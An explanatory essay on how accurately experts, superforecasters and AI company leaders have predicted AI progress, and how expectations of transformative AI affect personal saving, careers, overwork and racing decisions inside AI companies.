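Some of the accuracy may have been luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the final score among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. Combining the two groups may be why the overall median was so close to 40.7%. The later group seems to have overreacted to one impressive result, which is a risk for anybody who sees a new model early.

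Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The survey used an old figure for OpenAI, so respondents started from a total of $4.7 billion when the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the old figure explains less than a quarter of the error. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was nearly fivefold in a year and surprised even people who expected AI to transform the world.

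Their own uncertainty ranges didn't allow for this. Forecasters could give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained it, but on revenue only 58% did. The average across the seven questions was 77%, close to the expected 80%. But this is limited evidence that the forecasters judged their uncertainty well, because everyone who answered a question was forecasting the same outcome, so the average reflects only seven events.

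The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for helping with biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, but the forecasters, who were good at predicting test scores, weren't obviously good at predicting these danger ratings.

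Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but a gap at least that large would appear 39% of the time if there were no real difference. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same test scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, yet someone with his views might score perfectly on a benchmark survey. So a good one-year record on questions mostly about benchmarks can't show whose date for AGI to believe.

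### Forecasts that AI overtook within months

Forecasters on LEAP, the monthly panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public, have already been badly wrong on some questions. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published these forecasts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says the question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher.

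A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. The best models before GPT-5.2 had each solved one problem, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average would get five or more of the 15 right about one time in six. The experts still got the score wrong, but the five-year error may overstate how badly they misjudged the model's ability.

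Forecasts of progress on FrontierMath may have been even further off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that in 2025 the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and 23% of experts expected at least 90%. The public's median was 50%. These forecasts covered the benchmark's first three tiers. Tier 4 is much harder, and some panelists defended low forecasts by noting that AI could solve less than 10% of it. A year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 probably also does well on the first three tiers, which are easier.

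The panel also estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by certain dates. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median estimates, from August and September 2025, as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the median rises steadily between 2030 and 2040, it passes 50% in about 2037.

Two candidates appeared within 15 months. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can ever break down, or "blow up". The mathematician Diego Córdoba, quoted in Quanta Magazine, said that ten years ago nobody believed the equations could blow up. According to Scientific American, Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method called forcing over several years, so the AI result built on important human work. The computer-checked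 proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The institute does not appear to have scored the question yet, and the rules are open to interpretation. They require AI to have contributed something that people probably couldn't have produced without it. If Masullo's human-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, a judge might still doubt that Claude's help was necessary. Several panelists also thought that a proof would count only once the Clay Mathematics Institute had awarded the prize, which it can't do until two years after publication. On that reading, a proof from November 2026 would come too late for the 2027 deadline but could count for 2030.

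If the judges accept either result for all three dates, the median expert's Brier scores will be 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. A single proof would settle all three forecasts, so they are not separate tests.

Panelists who gave high probabilities often cited a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Those who gave low probabilities tended either not to mention it or to dismiss what companies said. One of them cited the Clay institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. On this question, the panelists who gave weight to Hassabis's statement forecast better than those who discounted it.

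The panel has also asked when AI would overtake superforecasters at forecasting. When the institute published the answers in February 2026, Good Judgment, the company that identifies superforecasters, objected that "bullish" was the wrong word for its members' views. It also complained, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the institute's summary left out nuance from the full report. In July an analysis by the institute suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, against hundreds of entrants.

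### What company leaders said would happen

Leaders of frontier companies are the clearest example of insiders with a public forecasting record. They have made several predictions with deadlines but rarely gave probabilities.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI "will superset the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
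| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | In three to six months, "AI is writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Too early |
| Demis Hassabis, January 2025 | "Close to solving" a Millennium problem, within "a year or year and a half" | July 2026 | Missed, but a rival announced a result two months later |
| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
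| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during" Donald Trump's second term | January 2029 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, May 2025 | AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
| Elon Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined by 2030, with a probability of "~100%" | 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, August 2025 | Something we could reasonably call AGI, maybe in "the next five to 10 years" | 2035 | Open |

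Musk's prediction that AI would match any person at everything in 2025 failed by a wide margin. Such a system would have to judge philosophical arguments as well as a good philosopher, and METR found models worse than people at this in November 2026. But Musk had called the outcome "increasingly likely", which could mean that the chance had risen from 5% to 10%.

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was clearly wrong if he meant all the code in the world, but the miss was smaller at his own company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, eight months after his deadline, up from a few per cent before February 2025. That figure is the company's own, and it doesn't measure how much of the thinking people still did. But a forecaster in early 2025 who expected the share to stay below 20% would have been much further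 off. Amodei also said that AI "may" write essentially all code within a year, but because he said "may", no outcome could have shown him to be wrong.

Hassabis's forecast was also wrong, but by far less than the median LEAP expert's. DeepMind was working on Navier–Stokes with a team of mathematicians, so he presumably knew about progress that outsiders couldn't see. He was right that the problem was within reach but wrong about which company would announce a result first.

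All three predictions that have come due were too early. This doesn't show that leaders forecast worse than outsiders, because even the best available guess can easily be wrong about the date. Suppose a leader predicts that an event will happen in two years, an academic predicts 15, and it happens after three. Anyone who planned around the leader's date would have been better prepared than someone who planned around the academic's.

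Leaders' known predictions are also a biased sample, because journalists and critics repeat the boldest ones and rarely repeat cautious ones that came true. A fair test would collect everything one leader had said about dates over several years before checking how any of it turned out. The predictions would also need probabilities. Musk's "~100%" for 2030 can be scored, and it will get close to the worst possible score if he is wrong. Jack Clark's predictions for April and November 2027 can be checked sooner than most.

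### AI 2027 and earlier predictions

*AI 2027* includes many numerical predictions, which make it easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, an event predicted for two years after publication would happen after about three. This estimate assumes a constant pace, but the scenario depends on progress speeding up as AI takes over research.

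Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had been 2028, a year later than in the *AI 2027* scenario, so progress could have been slower than the scenario and still roughly as fast as he expected. Almost any detailed scenario will be wrong somewhere, so it is fairer to grade the forecasters on the dates and probabilities they published alongside it. They also graded themselves, which gives outsiders reason to check which measures they chose to count.

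In the past, expertise didn't obviously help people predict AI. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions looked much like non-experts', and predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates hadn't yet passed.

This is a reason not to trust someone's date just because they work on AI. But most of the 95 predictions were single dates without probabilities, and they predate the language models that gave forecasters measured trends to extend. People who predict something 20 years ahead also risk little, because they may have retired before the prediction fails. Amodei and Altman have chosen dates that will arrive while they are probably still in charge, so by early 2029 it should be much clearer whether today's leaders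 know more than their predecessors did.

### Abilities and effects

Forecasters in 2022 underestimated what AI would be able to do, and so did the LEAP panel in 2025. This doesn't show that they also underestimated how much AI would change jobs, companies and daily life, because an AI can win a gold medal in mathematics while most people's work stays the same.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive at the pace people with short timelines predict, but become useful only at the slower pace people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey for 2025 largely supports him, with one large exception. Revenue grew faster than either side expected, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful. Superforecasters also appear to have underestimated spending on training. In 2022, their median estimate was that the most expensive training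 run would cost $35 million by 2024, but a leak in 2023 put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of change, though. A company might buy AI for 10,000 employees and keep all of them, or buy it for ten programmers and stop hiring. Insiders might also be unusually good at forecasting revenue because they see new contracts before the public does, but no better than outsiders at forecasting what customers will do with the product.

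The AI Digest forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. Some thought job losses and fears about safety would make AI a leading national issue in 2025, but only about 0.6% of Americans named technology as the country's biggest problem. Epoch AI's analyst saw this as an example of technologists overestimating the importance of their technology, a habit economists have complained about. The protests and petrol bomb of 2026 suggest that the forecasters' main mistake may have been expecting this concern too soon.

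Most of LEAP's forecasts about daily life are for 2030. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American work hours by then, up from about 4% in late 2024, and self-driving cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster explains why he expected fewer driverless trips than the average expert did. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. In his view, AI's abilities improve faster than they can be put to use, because each city has its own rules and physical obstacles. If he is right, people who watch AI improve every day could judge its abilities accurately and still expect its effects too soon.

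LEAP could test this on real insiders by publishing separate scores for its 20 panelists from leading AI companies. If they forecast benchmarks better than the panel's economists do, but are no better on work hours and ride-hailing, they will have learned about the technology from their access but little about how quickly everyone else will use it.

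## Effects on saving, careers and health

People have to decide whether to save for retirement long before anyone can check forecasts of AGI. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, puts no money into his retirement account because he doesn't expect the world to be around when he retires. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reports a similar view from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw on such savings, if people are still here.

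The physicist Richard Feynman felt much the same after helping to build the atomic bomb. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he recalls sitting in a New York restaurant and thinking about how far the damage from a Hiroshima-sized bomb would reach. When he saw people building a bridge or a road, he thought they were crazy to make new things. Almost 40 years later, he wrote that he had been wrong and was glad they had gone ahead.

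New York's survival doesn't show that Feynman overestimated the danger. If the chance of a war that destroyed the city had been 2% a year, the city would have had a 45% chance of surviving 40 years. But even at that level of risk, he would have been wrong to think a new bridge was pointless, because one built to last 50 years would have provided about 31 years of use on average. Knowing far more than the builders about what a bomb could do didn't make Feynman a better judge of whether to build bridges.

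### What the belief justifies

If savings have a chance q of becoming useless each decade, money set aside for n decades keeps a share (1 − q)^n of its value to the saver. Money set aside for 30 years keeps 73% of its value if the chance is 10% a decade, and 12.5% if it is 50%.

Money that keeps 73% of its value is still worth saving. Suppose Dana has $100 to divide between her working life and her old age, and a 1% cut in spending hurts her equally whether she is rich or poor, a common assumption in economics. Leaving interest aside, she should save $50 if she is sure to need it in old age. If there is a 10% chance each decade that she will stop needing it, she should save $42, and if the chance is 50%, she should save $11. The chance would have to reach about 78% a decade before she should save less than $1.

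Dana can stop saving sooner if she will have other income in old age. With a pension of $10 on the same scale, she should stop at 54% a decade, and with a generous one of $50, at 21%.

Most insiders who have given a number put the risk below all of these thresholds. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also quotes Evan Hubinger, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The safety leaders' median estimate for extinction or disempowerment by 2100 was 25%. Even if all of that risk fell before Dana retired, her savings would keep three-quarters of their value. Soares is far more certain of disaster, so his decision makes sense given what he believes. A colleague who admires him but puts the risk at 20% can't use the same reasoning.

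Many insiders think the danger is concentrated in the next few years, which makes the risk per decade misleading. Someone who sees a 40% chance of catastrophe by 2035 and almost none afterwards should value her pension at about 60% of what it would otherwise be worth, however far off her retirement is.

American employers often match what staff pay into a retirement account, which further weakens the case for stopping contributions. If an employee pays in $1,000 and the company matches it in full, the account holds $2,000. Taking the money out early usually incurs a 10% penalty, so she would have $1,800 before income tax instead of $1,000 in wages. She might gain by contributing even if she expects the world to end in five years, provided the plan lets her withdraw the money and the employer's contribution already belongs to her.

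People who stop saving because they expect radical change can also lose a lot of money if they turn out to be wrong. Someone who skips saving $500 a month from age 30 to 35 would have about $143,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% annual return after inflation.

### Abundance and unemployment

Hendrycks expects full automation, which would affect saving differently because people would still be alive to spend their money. If AI made almost everything cheap and everyone shared in it, an extra $100,000 would hardly matter, and Dana would have a good reason to spend more now. But cheap goods don't guarantee everyone a share. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which households expect control of AI labour to go to people in proportion to their wealth. These households have a reason to build up wealth before AI arrives, even though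 they expect much faster growth.

Fear of unemployment is a stronger reason to save. Suppose Leo earns $100 this decade and expects to earn $100 in the next, so he has no need to save or borrow. If he comes to believe there is an even chance that AI will take his job and leave him with $20 in benefits, he should save $29. If he also believes there is a 10% chance that everyone will die before the second decade begins, he should still save about $26.

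If any of Jasmine Sun's sources expect to lose their own jobs in the mass layoffs they forecast, the forecast is mostly a reason for them to save more. They might still reasonably avoid a retirement account, because someone who loses her job at 40 needs money she can withdraw right away.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

These calculations describe what people should do, but economists have also studied what people did when they feared nuclear war. Joel Slemrod's *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) found that private saving in the United States was significantly lower when the threat was greater. The effect was large, but Slemrod didn't consider the evidence conclusive.

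Slemrod (1986), in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, added measures of the threat of nuclear war to a standard statistical model of saving. One was the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves closer to midnight when its experts think the danger has grown. The clock moved only 11 times in its first 40 years, so it is hard to separate the effect of fear of war from the effects of everything else that influences saving, such as inflation and taxes. The clock also reflects the views of experts, and ordinary savers may have been worried at other times.

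Surveys of individuals avoid both problems. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving rather than drawing on their savings, and they planned to save less. The pattern remained after Russett and Slemrod controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological differences. It could still have another cause, since someone whose life is going badly may both save less and be more afraid of nuclear war.

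Fear seems to have reduced saving without stopping it. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. Yet households saved a larger share of their income that year than they typically did in the 2000s. Perhaps many people expected to survive a world war, or gave the pollster a number they didn't feel strongly enough to act on. AI researchers who say 20% and keep paying into their pensions may be doing the same, although they are also right to keep paying at 20%.

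### What interest rates can reveal

If enough investors expected AI to transform or end the world soon, their saving decisions should affect interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in early 2023. People who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Lenders can then charge more. A simplified version of the standard formula is

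r = ρ + δ + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of spending per person and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If investors expected growth of 30% a year, it would be 31%.

Long-term interest rates were low at the time, so either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) develops this argument and supports it with evidence from many countries that higher growth expectations raise long-term rates. The December 2024 version, retitled *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, makes the same case.

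Low rates are good evidence that investors don't expect explosive growth, but much weaker evidence that they don't expect extinction. A 10% chance of extinction per decade is about 1% a year, so it would raise the rate in this example from 3% to 4%. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily hide a difference that small. Investors could therefore share Hubinger's estimate without anyone being able to tell from interest rates.

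Some critics doubt that people who expect doom would borrow and splurge. They argue that such people have reason to plan for survival, because their choices make a lasting difference only if they survive. Slemrod's finding that frightened Americans saved less is some evidence against this. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a different objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings things that nobody can buy yet, such as a drug that slows ageing, people might save up for them instead of spending now.

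The most serious difficulty is that transformative AI could push interest rates in either direction. In Maresca's 2025 model, competition for wealth raises one-year rates from about 3% to between 10% and 16%. But in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), he finds that the rate on safe assets can fall almost to zero even as growth rises from 2% to 11%. This could happen if, for example, people who fear losing their wages buy safe assets and drive down their return. Millions of workers saving as Leo does would have that effect. In the same model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so AGI affects shares much more visibly than bonds.

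*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that US bond yields fell when companies released major AI models. In a simple model, that means investors lowered their forecasts of growth, or thought that extinction or an economy without scarcity had become less likely. Under Maresca's later assumptions, the same fall could mean the opposite. Dana therefore can't tell from bond prices whether the insiders are right, though the prices suggest that few large investors are acting on a belief in imminent explosive growth.

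### Changing careers and putting off plans

Changing career can make sense at a much lower probability of catastrophe than giving up saving. A 10% chance only slightly reduces the value of a pension, but it is more than enough to make prevention important work. Whether to change career then depends on whether one more person can help, and on what that person would do otherwise.

Similar fears have led people to different decisions. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that one researcher left Anthropic in February 2026, partly to write poetry about "the place we find ourselves", and that an OpenAI researcher left the same week over ethical concerns. Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels resigned from Google DeepMind in September. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chughtai feared AI was advancing faster than research on aligning it, and that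 Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years. Samuel Marks has similar fears but stays at Anthropic to work on safety. All of them could be acting reasonably, because they may disagree about how much good they can do inside a company.

Expecting AGI soon can also make long plans seem foolish. Sarah, the writer who tries to live in the Slow World, describes people who think it is tragic to make a five-year career plan, or hopeless to plan more than six months ahead. Spencer Greenberg of Clearer Thinking warns that believing you have only one option leads to bad choices, such as staying in the wrong job. Sarah thinks believing you have very little time does the same.

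If a student thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will make her doctorate worthless before she finishes, whether she should start it depends on her alternatives. If she would otherwise take a job that AI is just as likely to eliminate, the forecast gives her little reason to give up the doctorate. She has a stronger reason to take other work instead if that work matters mainly in the next three years and the university will hold her place.

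### Eighty to a hundred hours a week

The expectation that the next few years matter most also gives people a reason to work as much as they can. *AI workers are putting in 100-hour weeks in tech arms race* (Olson and Bobrowsky, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes top researchers and executives who worked 80 to 100 hours a week. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams* quotes Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, who said they were "basically trying to speedrun 20 years of scientific progress in two years". Madhavi Sewak of Google DeepMind said everyone was working all the time and there seemed to be no natural stopping point.

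Someone who works 100 hours a week and sleeps eight hours a night has 12 hours a week left for meals, travel, family and everything else. Many of the researchers said the pace had worn them down and kept them from friends and family, but they repeatedly said they worked these hours by choice.

Axios' *Overwork is so back* (2025) notes that the longest hours appear limited to AI experts in great demand, some of whom earn seven figures. TweakTown's *OpenAI, Meta and Google workers say AI jobs mean 90-hour weeks* describes workers with less say, who face weekend shifts and crisis meetings, and some of whom were moved to AI teams without a choice.

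People can work such weeks without believing that AGI is imminent. Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models, wrote Interconnects' *Burning out* soon after the Journal's report. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive suddenly and end the work, and calls AI progress "a long-haul now". Yet he describes himself as sinking into burnout. He blames rising technical standards, the shrinking time left for a team to catch up with the leaders, and the amount of detail a researcher has to keep in mind. Around the launch of ChatGPT, the later stages of training a model had two or three clearly separate steps. Now teams merge and rearrange many versions of a model, and Lambert spends much of his time trying to predict what will go wrong next.

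Ordinary trouble at work can also wear people down. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, links low morale and departures at Google DeepMind with delayed models, and reports that staff said tensions had been building for months. A DeepMind researcher's tiredness may therefore come from worry about superintelligence or from ordinary pressures such as missed deadlines.

The World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2021 that people who work at least 55 hours a week have a 35% higher risk of stroke and a 17% higher risk of dying from heart disease than people who work 35 to 40. Those figures come from observational studies across many occupations, so they may not apply exactly to well-paid programmers in their twenties. The risk of stroke is small at that age, and losing sleep and friends probably matters more.

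### Tired people judging difficult questions

Lambert, who rowed on a Cornell University team that won three championships in four years, thinks AI researchers should learn from athletes to value rest. He believes that tiredness can reduce mental sharpness faster than physical performance, and that overwork pushes people towards narrower and less creative approaches. As his own burnout deepens, his writing gets worse and he loses his ability to spot technical dead ends. If the same happens to others, long hours could waste some of the time they are meant to save, because teams may spend weeks on dead ends they failed to spot.

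This is one man's account of himself, and METR's first trial with programmers showed how badly skilled people can misjudge their own productivity. Experiments offer his account some support. *Effects of Stress on Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2016), by Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand, combined studies with more than 1,800 participants. Stressed people took more risks and chased rewards more, mainly in tasks where doing so was a mistake. The average effect was small, about enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Laboratory stress tends to last minutes, for example while a participant gives a speech or holds a hand in ice water, so it may be a poor guide to the effects of a year of deadlines.

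Research on scarcity is more relevant to the feeling that time is running out. For *Some Consequences of Having Too Little* (2012), Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir gave some players of a guessing game much less time per round than others, and let them borrow seconds from later rounds at high interest. Players with little time borrowed too much, and did worse than players who were equally short of time but couldn't borrow.

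Another experiment from the same paper suggested that scarcity wears out people's attention. It did not replicate when Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, of which 13 held up. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then repeated their own studies, and the borrowing results held up but the attention result didn't. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) repeated 20 studies of scarcity from across the field and found some strong successes and some clear failures. So there is fairly good evidence that people who are short of time borrow too much from later, at least in games, but poor evidence that the shortage itself makes them think less clearly.

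A researcher who sleeps six hours a night to finish an experiment is borrowing in this sense, and she may not notice her impairment. Hans Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) limited volunteers' sleep for two weeks. Those allowed six hours a night or less became as impaired on some tests as people who had missed up to two whole nights, but they felt only slightly sleepy. Lambert could see that his essays were getting worse, but a colleague who spends the same week deciding which experiments to run might not find out for months that she chose badly.

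## Effects on decisions inside AI companies

When the leaders of an AI company act on the expectation of radical change, everyone else shares the risk, whereas a researcher who gives up her pension or her sleep because of it mostly harms herself. Some of these leaders say they fear the technology but have concluded that they should build it.

### Why someone who fears AI might build it

Let a be the chance of catastrophe if a company builds very advanced AI, b the chance if a rival builds it, and q the chance that the rival succeeds if the company abstains. On risk alone, building is better only if

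a < q × b

Suppose the leaders put the risk at 10% if they build AI (a) and 20% if a rival does (b). If the rival is certain to succeed without them (q = 1), abstaining leaves a 20% risk, so they should build. If the rival has only a 40% chance, abstaining leaves an 8% risk, so they should stay out. Their decision changes with their estimate of the rival's chances, even though they are equally afraid of AI in both cases.

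The argument for building therefore depends heavily on the belief that somebody will build the technology anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" and warned that believing doom is inevitable is self-fulfilling. The belief that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling too, because each company that acts on it gives the others more reason to think that nobody can stop.

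The calculation sets no upper limit on the risk a company can accept. If a rival is sure to succeed and would create a 50% risk, it favours building at a risk of 49%. Governments could reason the same way. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

### Counting the company's own effect on the race

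The leaders will probably estimate b from how the rival behaves today, but the rival is hurrying partly because of them. If the rival would run a risk of only 12% without the competition, and q is 80%, abstaining leaves a risk of 9.6%, slightly below the 10% from building. Entering the race can also raise q, because the company's results attract investors to the whole field and its former staff take what they learned to other companies. It can raise a as well, because the company has less time to make its own system safe.

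The figure for *a* also has to include the risk from the rival's AI, because building doesn't make the rival stop. If one company's AI carries a 10% risk and the other's an independent 20%, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 28%. Both companies would have to cut their risk to about 5% to bring the total down to about 10%. A careful company therefore reduces the total risk only if it replaces a careless company, protects the world from the careless company's AI, or makes that company more careful.

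Each company may also think it is the careful one, as Coxon said people at Anthropic do. If two companies each put their own risk at 10% and the other's at 20%, at least one of them is wrong, but both may decide to build.

Dario Amodei's defence is that a company can make its rivals more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the probability of an AI disaster isn't fixed and that good choices can make it very small. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices spread because they attract staff and customers. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. That would lower b, though he doesn't say by how much. He admits that the strategy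 works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's strategy makes rivals race towards superintelligence as well as better practices. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, so Mowshowitz doubts that leading is worth the extra speed. He also thinks Anthropic's standards are badly inadequate, in which case rivals could match them and still be too dangerous.

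Amodei counts the benefits of AI as well as the risks, and he believes it could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A large enough benefit could justify building even when a is greater than q times b. But if a rival is certain to succeed, patients will probably get most of those cures anyway. The benefits therefore add most to the case for building when q is low, which is when the argument from inevitability is weakest. Amodei can partly answer this objection by arguing that authoritarian states might build AI first and keep the benefits for themselves.

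### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this kind of competition mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains, the winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster, and a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

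The teams also differ from a single careful developer in how much they mind losing. The model calls this enmity and runs it from 0, when a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely, to 1, when it considers that as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader will choose a safety level of

s = d / e

where d is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The second team is willing to cut its own safety until winning would be no better for it than letting the leader win, and the leader has to stay just ahead of that.

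If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, the winner's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead, the chance of disaster falls to 40% if enmity is 0.5, and if enmity is 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still win. Leaders who believe nobody else would act responsibly could therefore make disaster more likely by taking large risks to avoid losing.

Extra teams can also make the race more dangerous. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a related model in which this happens because having more teams makes it more likely that at least one cuts corners and wins. If each team has a 10% chance of being reckless, the chance that at least one is reckless is 19% with two teams and 41% with five.

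Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were also surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's capabilities. But teams in their model can't agree on a common limit, and real companies that agreed on one would need this information to check whether their rivals were keeping to it.

### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simple race between two players. In each round, players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved her 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate payoff. Unsafe choices also raised her chance of a setback if she won or tied, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% in different versions of the game.

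The researchers had expected players to be safer when the maximum risk was higher, but unsafe choices were about as common at 90% as at 60%. Players' general attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns among 338 players, they found that players often copied their opponents. The odds that a player made an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after her opponent had made one, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

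Players who were behind also chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead. The evidence for this was weaker, because in one version of the analysis chance could easily have produced the result. The researchers found both patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs to be repeated. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI company's mistakes could harm everyone. Still, the results suggest that a rival's behaviour can matter more to people than the size of the danger.

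### Shortcuts and quick projects

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that competition could lead companies to shorten their safety tests even when they know the danger. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that companies often do this when a rival announces a breakthrough, but gives no figures. Among insiders, Lambert saw hurried teams skimp on evaluation, while Coxon saw no such compromise at Anthropic.

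Anthropic's security work in late 2026 is harder to interpret. The company found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Anthropic may have neglected security while growing quickly, but almost any large software company that searched hard enough would find thousands of flaws. To judge whether haste was to blame, an outsider would need to know how serious the flaws were and how long staff had known about them.

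There is less evidence that short timelines push researchers towards work that produces results soon, although the reasoning is simple. Suppose one safety project takes a year and has a 20% chance of producing something useful, while another takes four years and has a 60% chance. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI will make the work irrelevant, the longer project is better, because it has a 39% chance of helping and the shorter one has an 18% chance. If the yearly chance is 40%, the shorter project is better, because its chance of helping is 12% and the longer one's is 8%. A field could abandon its most promising long projects for this reason and regret it if AGI took 15 years. Counting the projects that researchers start and drop as their timelines change would show whether this is happening.

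Besides affecting how long projects take, the expectation can move people into safety work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 others are following.

### Who decides, and whether they wait

If the next few months matter more than the following decade, a chief executive can argue that boards and committees are too slow, and that only people who have seen the newest models should decide what to do with them. Belief in short timelines could plausibly concentrate authority in this way, but there is little direct evidence that it has. Secrecy would make this more likely, since people can't challenge a decision they don't know about.

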